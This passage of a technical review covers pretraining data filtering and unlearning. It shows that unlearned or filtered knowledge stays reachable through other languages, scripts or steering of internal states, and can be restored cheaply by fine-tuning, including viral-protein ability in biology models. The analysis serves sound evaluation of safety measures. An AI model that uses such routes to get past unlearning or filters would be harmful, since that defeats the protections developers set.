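The results look contradictory partly because the studies measure different things. Goldman and colleagues test whether a model that already knows a fact in one language can give it in another, while Gaber and colleagues measure how much each exposure contributes. If a fact appears thousands of times in German, the model could still give it in English even if each appearance contributes very little, so a transfer score of 65% and a value per exposure of 5.9% could both be right.

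The translated-test studies differ from a leak in more basic ways. Their models had finished pretraining and could already use both languages, so they had a good chance of connecting a Spanish answer with its English equivalent. Yao and colleagues then trained them on the same questions 36 times and tested them on those questions with the same answer options. In pretraining, a page the filter missed appears only once or a few times among billions of other tokens, and the fact may be worded differently each time. These studies show that transfer can happen under favourable conditions, but not how often it happens in practice.

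Gaber and colleagues' design is the closest to a filter leak. The facts are new to the model, appear a known number of times in varied wording, and arrive during pretraining with no translation to connect them. But the result may underestimate transfer from real leaks in German or Spanish, since the researchers tested no pair of natural languages that share a script and removed the shared names. It may also underestimate transfer in the largest current models, which train on far more text. On the other hand, it may overestimate transfer because half of the training data was in the second language. In an English corpus that is only a fraction of 1% foreign, a model may not learn the other language well enough to learn many facts from it.

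If Gaber and colleagues' Arabic results applied to the invented example, the 540 surviving foreign documents would be worth between 5 and 32 English ones to English users, far fewer than the 180 documents of English prose that also survived. The figure could be much higher if all 540 were in Spanish, but nobody has yet run this experiment in Spanish. For people who ask in the language of the documents, all 540 count in full.

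## What English-only unlearning and safety filtering left in other languages

If knowledge can cross from one language to another, forgetting might too. Researchers have tested this on unlearning, because developers who want a trained model to forget something often supply examples only in English. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The model had learned that one of these authors won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning in English, it named a made-up prize when asked in English but still gave the right one in French. After unlearning in French, it gave the right prize in neither language, although its French answer was only repeated fragments of the author's name.

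According to Farashah and colleagues, *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024) found that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, which leaves information exposed in languages with little training data. *Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2025) found that false information can spread through a model from one language to others, and that English-centred unlearning is not enough to remove it. It attributed the differences between languages mainly to how much training data each one has. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, has also been weaker in languages with little training data.

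### How to measure what is left

To put a number on residual access, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, compare the unlearned model with both the reference model and the model before unlearning:

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_trained − p_reference)

Here p is the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and p_trained is that probability before unlearning. To measure p, the researchers feed the model a question and its right answer, record the probability of each answer token given the correct tokens before it, and adjust for the answer's length.

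Suppose that p is 0.85 before unlearning, 0.36 afterwards, and 0.15 in the reference model, which can guess a little from the wording:

R = (0.36 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30

The unlearned model kept 30% of the access it gained from the target data, so unlearning removed 70%. Without the reference model, it would seem to have kept 42% (0.36 / 0.85). If p had instead dropped to 0.08, R would be −0.10 and removal would be 110%. That would be no better than 100%, because the model would give the right answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it.

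The formula is reliable only if the reference model was not trained on the target data. It is unstable when the trained model barely outperforms the reference, because the denominator is then close to zero. Skow and colleagues therefore counted a language only if p_trained was at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the reference.

### One fact in 174 combinations of language and script

Skow and colleagues translated facts from TOFU and a second benchmark into 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little training data. They taught the TOFU facts to versions of three small open-weight models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2), using a single language for each version and 27 languages per model. They then tested how well each of the 81 versions could use the facts in all the other languages.

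On average, learning a fact in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in that language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question's language changed, and 0.09 when the answer's language changed too. The models evidently understood foreign questions much better than they could express the fact in a foreign language. The researchers supplied the answers, so the 0.47 doesn't show that the models would have chosen to answer in the language of learning. But *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in answers that models wrote. A model that had learned facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when it was told to reply in English.

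Skow and colleagues then unlearned part of the material in the language of learning, using three methods:

- GradDiff adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers in the forget set less likely, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.
- SimNPO treats each right answer in the forget set as a response to avoid.
- RMU disrupts the internal states that the model computes when it processes the forget set.

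Each run stopped as soon as it had removed at least 95% of the access in that language. This makes the comparison fairer, because a method that ran for longer would otherwise appear to carry over better.

| | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the language of learning | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removal when only the question's language changed | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Removal when question and answer both changed | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
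| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

All three methods removed almost all access to the knowledge in the language the model had learned it in. With RMU and SimNPO, removal was below 90% in most other languages, and RMU left about three quarters of the access in its worst language. These are shares of what the model had gained in each language, which was often small, so 75% remaining doesn't mean the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

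GradDiff removed too much in some languages and too little in others, though it looks far better. Its average removal of 110.5% means it often pushed the right answer below the level of a model that had never learned it, but it still left 26% of the access in its worst language.

Checking only languages with little training data would miss some weak spots. Many of the worst cases were in such languages, but after unlearning with RMU, the targeted knowledge stayed most accessible in Russian for 27 of 70 models and in English for 10.

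### When the model learned the fact in several languages

In those experiments, each model had read the facts in only one language, but a model that trains on multilingual web text will often have read a well-known fact in several. Skow and colleagues also tested this case, with nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. They used SimNPO to unlearn the facts in one, two or three of those languages.

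English was the most effective single language for unlearning in eight of the nine models, and Indonesian was the most effective in the other. After unlearning in English, those eight models still kept between 64% and 77% of their access to the facts in the other five languages. With the same method, models that had learned the facts in only one language kept about 18% of their access in other languages. The two experiments tested different sets of languages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The likely reason is that a model trained on a fact in Arabic doesn't depend on English to recall it, so weakening the English version leaves much of the Arabic one in place.

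The obvious remedy is to unlearn in all six languages. The table gives averages over the nine models, and its last column shows how much the probability of correct answers fell for facts the models should have kept.

| Unlearning in | Answers that gave the full fact | Gibberish answers | Loss on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| The best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
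| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

After English-only unlearning, more than half of the answers across the six languages still gave the complete fact. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 13.7%, but one answer in six was then gibberish. Unlearning in all six did no more harm to the facts the models should have kept than unlearning in English alone, and unlearning in three well-chosen languages did less harm than either.

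### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

Skow and colleagues propose COVER, a method for choosing a few languages in which to do the unlearning so that its effect should spread to the rest. It uses harmless sentences in each language, so the developer can choose without first translating the material to be forgotten.

The method starts from the model's internal states. If the model represents a Spanish sentence much like its English translation, and unlike other English sentences, unlearning in one of these languages will probably affect the other. For a source language s and another language t, the researchers calculate

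margin(s, t) = average of [similarity to the sentence's own translation − similarity to the closest other sentence]

A simple version of the method scores each possible set of source languages and picks the set with the highest score. For each language outside the set, it finds the highest margin that any language in the set has with it, and the score is the average of these margins. For example, if the margin with Spanish is 0.30 for English and 0.10 for Arabic, a set that contains English and Arabic gets 0.30 for Spanish. COVER itself combines six measures of this kind, with weights fitted to the results of earlier unlearning runs.

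COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less residual access in the remaining three languages than the average over all 20 possible sets of three languages out of six. This improvement is modest, since 27% to 45% of access still remained in those languages. In four of the six tests, COVER chose the same languages as the simple version, and in one of the other two, reusing the best set from an earlier request worked much better. On news articles with human translations, the reduction was at most 6.1%.

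The experiments also show that the three languages that work best individually don't necessarily make the best set. With those three, Llama gave the full fact in 32.4% of its answers, against 25.7% with the set COVER chose. This may be because the strongest languages tend to influence the same neighbours and leave the same gaps.

### The same language in another script or other words

Hindi gives the clearest example of how narrow unlearning can be. Skow and colleagues asked about one fact in Devanagari, the usual script, and in romanised Hindi, keeping the answer in Devanagari both times. Unlearning with the romanised questions reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari. This is one example, but across 16 runs with two model families, unlearning was consistently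 much stronger when the test used the same script as the unlearning data, whichever script that was.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that script also affects how well unlearning in English carries over to other languages. With the best method in their study, it carried over to romanised Hindi but not to Hindi written in Devanagari. Romanised Hindi shares its alphabet, and therefore more of its tokens, with English, so this fits the evidence that shared tokens help facts transfer during ordinary learning.

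Wording within a language seems to matter less. Skow and colleagues had a language model reword English questions using 25 paraphrase types, including an unchanged control. They then compared the types in pairs to see which led a model unlearned with SimNPO to give the right answer a higher probability. Questions with a changed modal verb, such as those asking how someone "may have contributed" to a field, won 67.6% of their comparisons, but they had won 77.7% before unlearning, so they were easier to begin with. Two other types, which change how the clauses fit together or turn a question into a request, won slightly more often after unlearning than before.

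These rankings compare wordings but don't measure how much forgotten knowledge each one recovers. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured recovery directly by unlearning facts with one wording of each question and testing three others. On average, the new wordings changed the score on forgotten facts by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points, so they rarely brought a fact back. Wording mattered more for facts the models should have kept, where the gap reached 20.7 points.

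### Which way forgetting travels

The other 2026 studies all found that forgetting carries over unevenly between languages. Their results differ on how far it carries over, partly because the studies were designed differently.

| Study | Languages or scripts | Models | Material to forget | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | 10 | Aya Expanse 8B | Two invented authors | Share of the trained model's probability that remains |
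| Xiang and colleagues | 5 | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Two invented authors | Whether the answer has the same meaning as the right one |
| Lizzo and Heck | 7 | Llama and Mistral families, Aya-23 | Twenty invented authors | Statistical comparison with a reference model |
| Shao and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3.1 8B | Events after the model's release | Word overlap with the right answer |

Farashah and colleagues taught their model the facts in all ten languages and found that forgetting was mostly confined to the language used for unlearning. The pattern was very similar across three unlearning methods. The study's measure somewhat understates forgetting because it doesn't subtract a reference model's score, so even perfect unlearning would not bring the result to zero.

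Xiang and colleagues taught each model in one language and varied the language of unlearning. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English initially scored 93 on questions about the authors it would later be made to forget. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points, but unlearning in German lowered it by only 17, Turkish by 16, Russian by 13 and Chinese by 7. A model that had learned the same facts in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points after unlearning in English, although it scored only 11 when asked in English. Unlearning in a language can therefore be effective even if the model can hardly answer in it.

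Unlearning in English usually carried over well to other languages. Xiang and colleagues found that English and Chinese, which make up more of the training data, tended to affect other languages more than other languages affected them. In Lizzo and Heck's January study, forgetting also carried over better from English to other languages than the other way around. Shao and colleagues report an extreme case with GD, a method that combines gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on the rest. Unlearning in English left a score of 0.009 for the target facts in Bengali, while unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English.

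Lu and Koehn's explanation by amount of training data is incomplete. In Farashah and colleagues' experiments, unlearning in English left Russian with 38% of its original probability, whereas unlearning in Russian left English with only 20%. Xiang and colleagues found that a shared script and a shared language family each helped. Farashah and colleagues found the strongest correlation with grammatical similarity, but that correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which accounts for about 12% to 16% of the variation. Developers can't reliably predict from such factors in which languages a model will keep a fact, so they would have to test for it.

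Unlearning a behaviour may carry over to other languages better than unlearning a fact. Farashah and colleagues also trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" instead of a national stereotype in multiple-choice questions. It then chose fewer stereotypes in all ten languages. The model only had to learn one general habit that it could apply in any language.

### Precise removal or general damage

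When Shao and colleagues applied gradient ascent in English or Japanese alone, the target facts almost disappeared in all ten languages, which seems to contradict the other results. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the right answers less likely, without also training the model on the facts it should keep. On its own, this result would suggest that unlearning in a single language is enough.

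The researchers designed the benchmark to test this. It pairs each target fact with a neighbouring fact, about a similar subject, that the model should keep. For example, a target might be the damage from Hurricane Helene, paired with the damage from Hurricane Milton, another storm of the same season. The researchers also trained a reference model only on the neighbouring facts. The table gives average scores in the languages where they had not applied unlearning, and accuracy on a reading comprehension test in ten languages.

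| Model | Target facts | Neighbouring facts | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.763 | 80.9% |
| Reference model | 0.208 | 0.763 | 80.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.044 | 0.047 | 56.0% |
| GD | 0.144 | 0.214 | 71.9% |
| NPO | 0.111 | 0.391 | 56.7% |
| SimNPO | 0.164 | 0.433 | 61.1% |

Gradient ascent was as destructive to the neighbouring facts as to the targets. Its score on the targets is also far below that of the reference model. If word overlap takes the place of probability in the formula for residual access, the result is

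R = (0.044 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208) ≈ −0.29

A model that had forgotten only the target facts would have an R near zero and a score of about 0.763 on the neighbouring facts. The apparent success in English and Japanese was therefore general damage to the model, and it provides little evidence about whether precise forgetting carries over between languages.

The table also shows that, in languages other than the one used for unlearning, every method's average score on the target facts was below the reference model's. By this standard, the methods forgot too much overall. Shao and colleagues call the other methods' forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in those languages than in the language of unlearning. Some language pairs, such as Bengali and English with GD, did still leak badly, which the average doesn't show.

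A developer who tests only the language of unlearning would miss much of the damage. After SimNPO, the score on neighbouring facts was 0.779 in that language, slightly higher than before, but it fell to 0.433 in the others. None of the six methods tested could make models forget facts in one language and keep them in the others. This seems to conflict with Farashah and colleagues' finding that forgetting mostly stays in one language. One difference is that Farashah and colleagues removed only 40 questions, covering two authors, whereas Shao and colleagues' benchmark has 800 target facts. Removing more material probably takes larger changes to the model, which then spread further across languages.

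Lizzo and Heck found the same kind of damage in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, where gradient ascent reduced their measure of general usefulness to zero for every combination of English and Spanish. It also failed their test of forgetting, because the damaged models didn't resemble a model that had never learned the facts.

UNLEARN did better. It looks for the directions in the model's weights that carry the target facts and removes only those. After unlearning in English, all three models passed the test of forgetting in Spanish and kept 81% to 86% of their usefulness there. Passing means only that the test detected no difference from the reference model, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. Still, the result suggests that fairly precise forgetting can carry over between some languages, although with UNLEARN it did not carry over from English to Hindi in Devanagari.

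### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model may still have the knowledge even if it no longer gives the answer in any language a researcher tests. Xiang and colleagues compared the internal states of models before and after unlearning. The states had changed little in the early and middle layers, which process the question, and mostly in the late layers, where the model prepares its answer in a particular language.

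They then checked whether they could reverse the unlearning. They made a copy of the model forget some other authors and recorded how this shifted its internal states. When they subtracted that shift from the states of the original unlearned model, about half of the forgotten knowledge came back in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The shift came only from English questions about other authors, yet subtracting it also restored answers in the other languages. Random shifts of the same size had much less effect. The recovery figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the shift on the test questions. But a model that had really lost the facts could not have recovered them this way.

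Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe translations, other scripts, paraphrases and further training as access paths to the same information. They argue that forgetting on one path is not evidence that the information is inaccessible, and recommend that researchers state which paths they have tested. They also acknowledge that no set of tests can prove deletion, and that invented facts taught through fine-tuning may behave differently from information learned in pretraining.

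### What this implies for a pretraining filter

The same caution applies to a filtered model, since a developer who tests it only in English may overlook knowledge that it can use in Hindi. But the failures of unlearning don't measure how much a filter misses. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge the model already has and fails when the model can still use it in another language, whereas a filter fails when a document containing the knowledge gets into the training data. The unlearning results can therefore make an English filter look worse or better than it would be, depending on where the knowledge appears in the corpus.

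Suppose first that the target knowledge appears only in English. A filter that removed every document containing it would keep the model from learning it in any language, so the filtered model would itself be a reference model, with an R of zero in every language. In Skow and colleagues' experiments with one language of learning, unlearning in that language left an average of 18% of the access in other languages with SimNPO and 36% with RMU. Using those figures to estimate what the filter leaves would greatly overstate its failure.

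If the same knowledge appears in six languages and the filter recognises it only in English, the model still learns it directly from the other five, so R in those languages could be close to 1. Some of the knowledge may also transfer back into English. Unlearning in English left 64% to 77% of the access in the other languages and at most about 5% in English. In this case, those figures would understate the filter's failure, both in English and in the other languages.

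Residual access (R) can't be converted into recall either, because R compares probabilities of right answers while recall counts documents. RMU reached 90% removal in 18% of the other languages, but that result doesn't imply that an English filter would catch any particular share of non-English documents.

The formula also works for filtered models, with the filtered model in place of the unlearned one and an unfiltered model in place of the trained one, but the same score can have a different cause. An unlearned model with a high R in Hindi may have learned the fact only from English text and retained it after unlearning. A filtered model with the same score must have learned it from something still in the corpus, either a surviving document in some language or permitted text from which it could infer the answer.

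## Code, tables, images and biological sequences

A document can convey a fact through the logic of a program, the layout of a table or the content of a photograph, without stating it in a sentence. Text filters depend on words, but such documents contain few, and some of those may be removed before the filter runs.

### Names and logic in code

Doctors estimate a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, from the upper (systolic) and lower (diastolic) readings. Here are three versions of a Python function that calculates it:

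```python
def mean_arterial_pressure(systolic, diastolic):
    return diastolic + (systolic - diastolic) / 3

def calc_map(sbp, dbp):
    return dbp + (sbp - dbp) / 3

def f(a, b):
    return b + (a - b) / 3
```

A cardiology blocklist that includes "mean arterial pressure" would miss even a function named `mean_arterial_pressure`, because underscores join the words. A developer can fix this by replacing underscores with spaces before the search. The name `calc_map` uses abbreviations that doctors would recognise but that may be missing from the list. If the function is named `f` and contains no medical words, a text filter can't connect it with blood pressure.

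A model may learn the arithmetic from `f` but not what the result means, because it has nothing to connect the function with either. `calc_map` is the more serious gap, because a model that has seen "sbp" and "dbp" explained elsewhere can work out what the formula is for. Real programs often have comments and documentation, and a filter that removes whole files because of the words in them also removes the logic.

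Published filters for code mostly check quality and security. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a corpus drawn mainly from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developers discarded duplicates and files with syntax errors, which helped cut the raw data by about 98%, and then had a model score each remaining file for quality. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes pattern rules that detect known exploits and unsafe functions, but finds no widely adopted standard for checking the safety of code corpora. None of these checks filters by subject, so a well-written program that calculates blood pressure would pass them all.

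*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that several open-source quality filters have low recall of documents containing code. Recall here is the share of useful code documents that a filter keeps, so it doesn't measure how much target knowledge a subject filter would catch. The result suggests that adding code to a classifier's training data may not be enough for it to recognize code reliably. Code made up 18.2% of the roughly one million examples in a dataset used to train one of the classifiers, but that classifier still found fewer code documents than the paper's own method. A subject filter with the same weakness would let code on its target subject through, as it might pages in an unfamiliar language.

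### What remains of a table after text extraction

Web pages store text, tables and code in HTML, a markup language that specifies how a browser displays them. Before any subject filter runs, an extraction program converts each page to plain text. The filter and the model both receive this text, so both lack whatever the extractor loses.

For example, a page on high blood pressure might have a table with the headings "Hypertension category" and "Systolic pressure (mmHg)" and a row with the values "Stage 1" and "130–139". Without the headings, the row contains no medical term. A model would learn little from the row alone, but it might still learn what the row means if the paragraph above mentions hypertension.

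Splitting a long document can have the same effect, because only the first piece of a table contains the headings. With the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used, one piece with headings can be enough to remove the whole document. If a developer removed only the flagged pieces, the other rows would stay in the corpus.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three common extractors on web pages with data tables or code blocks. They added the extracted pages to the training data of two sets of 7-billion-parameter models, then tested one set on questions about Wikipedia tables and the other on short programming tasks.

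| Extractor | What it does to tables | Table questions | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Separates columns with spaces, sometimes merging them | 11.9% | 25.0% |
| trafilatura | Converts them to a simple text layout, sometimes losing cell contents | 3.7% | 24.0% |
| jusText | Generally removes them | 1.6% | 21.4% |
| No added pages | | 1.1% | 22.5% |

The models learned far more from tables extracted with resiliparse than from the same tables extracted with the other programs. O'Brien and colleagues filtered DCLM, a web corpus extracted with resiliparse, so its tables probably reached their models in a fairly usable form. Their blocklist could match terms in those tables as it does in prose, unless merged columns had broken a term.

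A better extractor passes more intact code to both the filter and the model. *AICC* (2025) introduces an extractor based on a language model and scores how closely each program's output matches the correct version of a code block, where 1 is identical. The new extractor scored 0.91, trafilatura 0.13 and resiliparse 0.06. Low scores can reflect damaged formatting rather than missing code, since trafilatura frequently strips the indentation and resiliparse often drops the markers that separate code from the surrounding text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding pages extracted by either trafilatura or resiliparse still improved the average programming score of models that had already trained on a large corpus. A developer who switches extractors would have to measure the filter's recall again, because the filter would receive different text.

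Li and colleagues also recommend combining several extractors. When they ran the same cleaning steps on the output of all three, only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Keeping every page that passed with at least one gave them up to 71% more text. This rule is sensible for a quality filter but risky for a subject filter. If one extractor drops the words that a blocklist would have matched, that version of the page can stay in the corpus even if the filter flagged the others. A developer who combines extractors should therefore remove a page when any version of it is flagged.

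None of these studies measured how much target knowledge a subject filter finds in code or tables, so the recall of 0.30 in the earlier worked example remains an invented figure.

### Pictures, captions and scanned pages

A text filter may miss information in images that a multimodal model, which processes both images and text, can learn. Suppose a developer wants to keep zebras out of a corpus, and someone has posted a photograph of one with the caption "Our day at the safari park". The filter checks only the caption and passes it because it contains nothing about zebras. This does no harm if the model trains only on text, but a multimodal model also trains on the photograph and can learn from it what a zebra looks like.

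A scanned page is an image, so the developer of a text-only model first runs character recognition software on it. The filter and the model both receive the resulting text. The software might turn "thrombosis" into "thrornbosis", because "r" and "n" together look like "m". A blocklist would then miss the word, though it could still match others on the page. A multimodal model trained on the scan itself may read the word correctly even though the filter received the misspelling. The image studies described below did not measure how often this happens or how well filters find target knowledge in scanned pages.

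In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated tools can find every picture of a child in a dataset of captioned images, so that developers can exclude these pictures when training image generators. They compared more than 20 methods, including keyword searches of captions, models that answer questions about an image, and software that estimates age from a face. The best method found 94% of the pictures. Captions and images both contributed to detection, so a filter that used only one would have missed more. Creţu and colleagues point out that missing 6% would still leave millions of such pictures in datasets with billions of images.

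*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) contains 10,000 hand-labelled image-caption pairs for testing detectors of children, including drawings and pictures without a visible face. The captions come from a carefully cleaned collection. The paper warns that detectors that rely on captions will do worse on noisier ones, so recall on ordinary web data may be lower.

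Filters also miss a great deal in very large collections. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its developers discarded pairs if either an image filter or a text filter flagged sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. They also provided a tool to blur faces automatically, but warned that face detection could fail. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the collection, estimates that the tool missed at least 100 million faces, though its recall can't be calculated without the total number of faces. The audit also found captions that still named people whose faces the tool had blurred, which shows why developers have to check both the image and its caption.

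### A model that can see a pizza but not name it

Removing image-caption pairs can have a large effect on a multimodal model. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) built models by combining an image component and a language model that had been trained separately. They used image-text pairs to train the two to work together, leaving out pairs about a few everyday things such as pizzas and umbrellas. They tested the resulting models on about 100 photographs of each omitted thing.

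A model with 7 billion parameters named the objects missing from its training pairs in 21.5% of the photographs, compared with 87.3% when it trained on all the pairs. In a much smaller captioning model, the figure fell from 84.0% to 1.2%. The test accepted only answers containing the right word, so the 7-billion-parameter model got no credit for describing a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. It also called an umbrella a kite, but it recognised a toothbrush.

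Gideoni and colleagues deliberately chose things that both components of these models had already learned, so the language model could still answer a written question about pizza. The filtering removed the image-text pairs that would have connected pictures of pizza with the word. A developer who wants to remove a subject altogether would also have to filter the data used to train each component.

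Ready-made components make filtering harder. The type of model that Gideoni and colleagues trained normally uses CLIP, an image component already trained on image-caption pairs. With CLIP, the model could have benefited from pairs their filter had not screened. They instead used a component trained only to sort images into categories.

The main experiments on filtering knowledge out of text don't show how well their methods would work with images. O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models and suggest studying multimodal ones in future work. Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiments also used text-only models.

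### Excluding biological sequences by label

Some of the most direct measurements of filtering data other than prose come from biology. Scientists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters, and a sequence model learns to predict these letters much as a language model predicts words. Researchers use such models to study proteins and predict the effects of mutations. Public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can exclude a whole category by its label without examining the sequences themselves.

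Some developers have excluded viral data from training as a precaution against misuse. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data of ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

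Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), from Scale AI, Princeton University and other institutions, tested how well the exclusion worked in Evo 2. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, they measured how well the model predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of infection. They correlated the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

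Evo 2's own predictions had an average correlation of only 0.034, as its developers intended. Wei and colleagues then used some of the laboratory measurements to fit a probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from a larger model's internal states. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.159, with no change to Evo 2 itself. Training Evo 2 further on the excluded kind of data raised the correlation of its own predictions to 0.164. Both results were close to those of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses. They conclude that filtering may leave useful information in a model's internal states.

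The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They also fitted the probe to Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's result was 52.8% better, which implies a correlation for Llama of about

0.159 / 1.528 ≈ 0.10

The probe could therefore reach about two thirds of the score without a DNA model, probably because it learned from the laboratory measurements. ESM-2 is also a weak model to compare against, since Maiwald and colleagues note that it does relatively poorly on viral proteins. The researchers had no version of Evo 2 trained with the viral data, so they couldn't tell how much excluding that data had reduced its performance. Wei, Siegel and Henderson also stress in their summary of the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that correlations of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse.

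### What permitted proteins still taught

Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models on data with and without viral proteins to compare them. The models used the ESM-2 design and had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers tested four filters of different breadth. The broadest removed all proteins labelled as viral and others that closely resembled them. A filter that relied on labels alone would have kept these lookalikes, which are roughly equivalent to paraphrased text that gets past a text filter.

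The effect on mutation predictions was clear only in the two largest models. The table shows how much the correlation with laboratory measurements rose between the smallest model and the largest.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without proteins labelled as viral | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. The 36% figure is an estimate of how much of the improvement the permitted proteins could still provide, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%. Filtering also reduced the ability to predict hidden letters in viral proteins more in larger models than in smaller ones, in line with text experiments on model size.

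Permitted data could also help after pretraining. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model, which had not had this extra training. An unfiltered model given the same training was still 0.091 ahead.

What a model learned about one group of viruses did not carry over well to others. When the researchers excluded only some viral families from the training data, their medium-sized models mostly got worse on those families and stayed about as good on the rest. Wei and colleagues found a similar limit in Evo 2. Further training helped with close relatives of the sequences used, but much less, or not at all, with more distant ones. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, a single family accounted for about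 three quarters of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. An average over all viruses can therefore hide large differences between them.

Further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than 80 dollars in processor time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' text filter would cost less than 100 dollars. Neither figure includes the work of collecting suitable data. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, but O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than 200,000 dollars for making the WMDP datasets and tests.

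The researchers trained each model in the study only once and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and they think longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. They measured how well the models predict protein properties, not how much harm someone could do with the models.

### How far the comparison with text goes

Labels on biological sequences let a developer remove nearly everything in a category from the training data, so whatever the model can still do in that category must come mostly from permitted data. In text, it is hard to separate the effect of permitted data from that of documents the filter missed. The protein results support the view that removing the data on a subject can weaken a model in that subject, at least until someone trains it on the missing data, while leaving related abilities intact.

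Results from protein models don't show how many translated or paraphrased documents a text filter would miss. Not every forum post has a reliable subject label, and a protein database has no equivalent of a German patient leaflet that repeats an English article. A protein model also learns patterns that recur across many related sequences, while a language model can learn a complete fact from a few sentences. The 36% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much a language model would infer about medicine from permitted biology texts.

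Researchers could repeat the probe experiment on a filtered language model, which might also have information in its internal states that doesn't appear in its answers. A good score would mean little without comparisons to the same model trained on unfiltered data and to a model that had no chance to learn the subject.

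## How much the surviving text teaches a model

A filter that removes 99% of the documents on a subject may leave the model with more than 1% of the ability it would otherwise have had. A model usually learns more from its first few million words in a language than from a few million more added to billions, so a small leak can have a large effect. Researchers measure this effect by training a new model for each amount of surviving target text, which few can afford to do with large models.

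### Spanish stories that a filter missed

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an experiment of this kind with Spanish as the target. The researchers had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories (466 million tokens) into Spanish (718 million tokens). They wanted a model with 64 million parameters to learn English but not Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could simulate a filter with any recall by leaving a random share of the Spanish stories in the corpus.

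The model's loss on Spanish text measured how well it had learned Spanish. Loss is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. With plain filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once a small share of the Spanish stories survived. A filter with 99% recall would leave about 7 million Spanish tokens in this corpus, and the model trained on what was left had a lower loss on Spanish than one trained after perfect filtering.

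Factual knowledge would probably return more slowly than knowledge of a language. Spanish stories share a grammar and most everyday words, so a random 1% of them teaches a little of everything, but the same share of medical articles leaves out most of the facts in the rest.

### How gradient masking contains missed text

The study's main purpose was to test selective gradient masking, an alternative to filtering. It is a variant of gradient routing, a technique introduced in *Gradient Routing* for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. The developer keeps the target text in the corpus, tries to confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, and then deletes that part.

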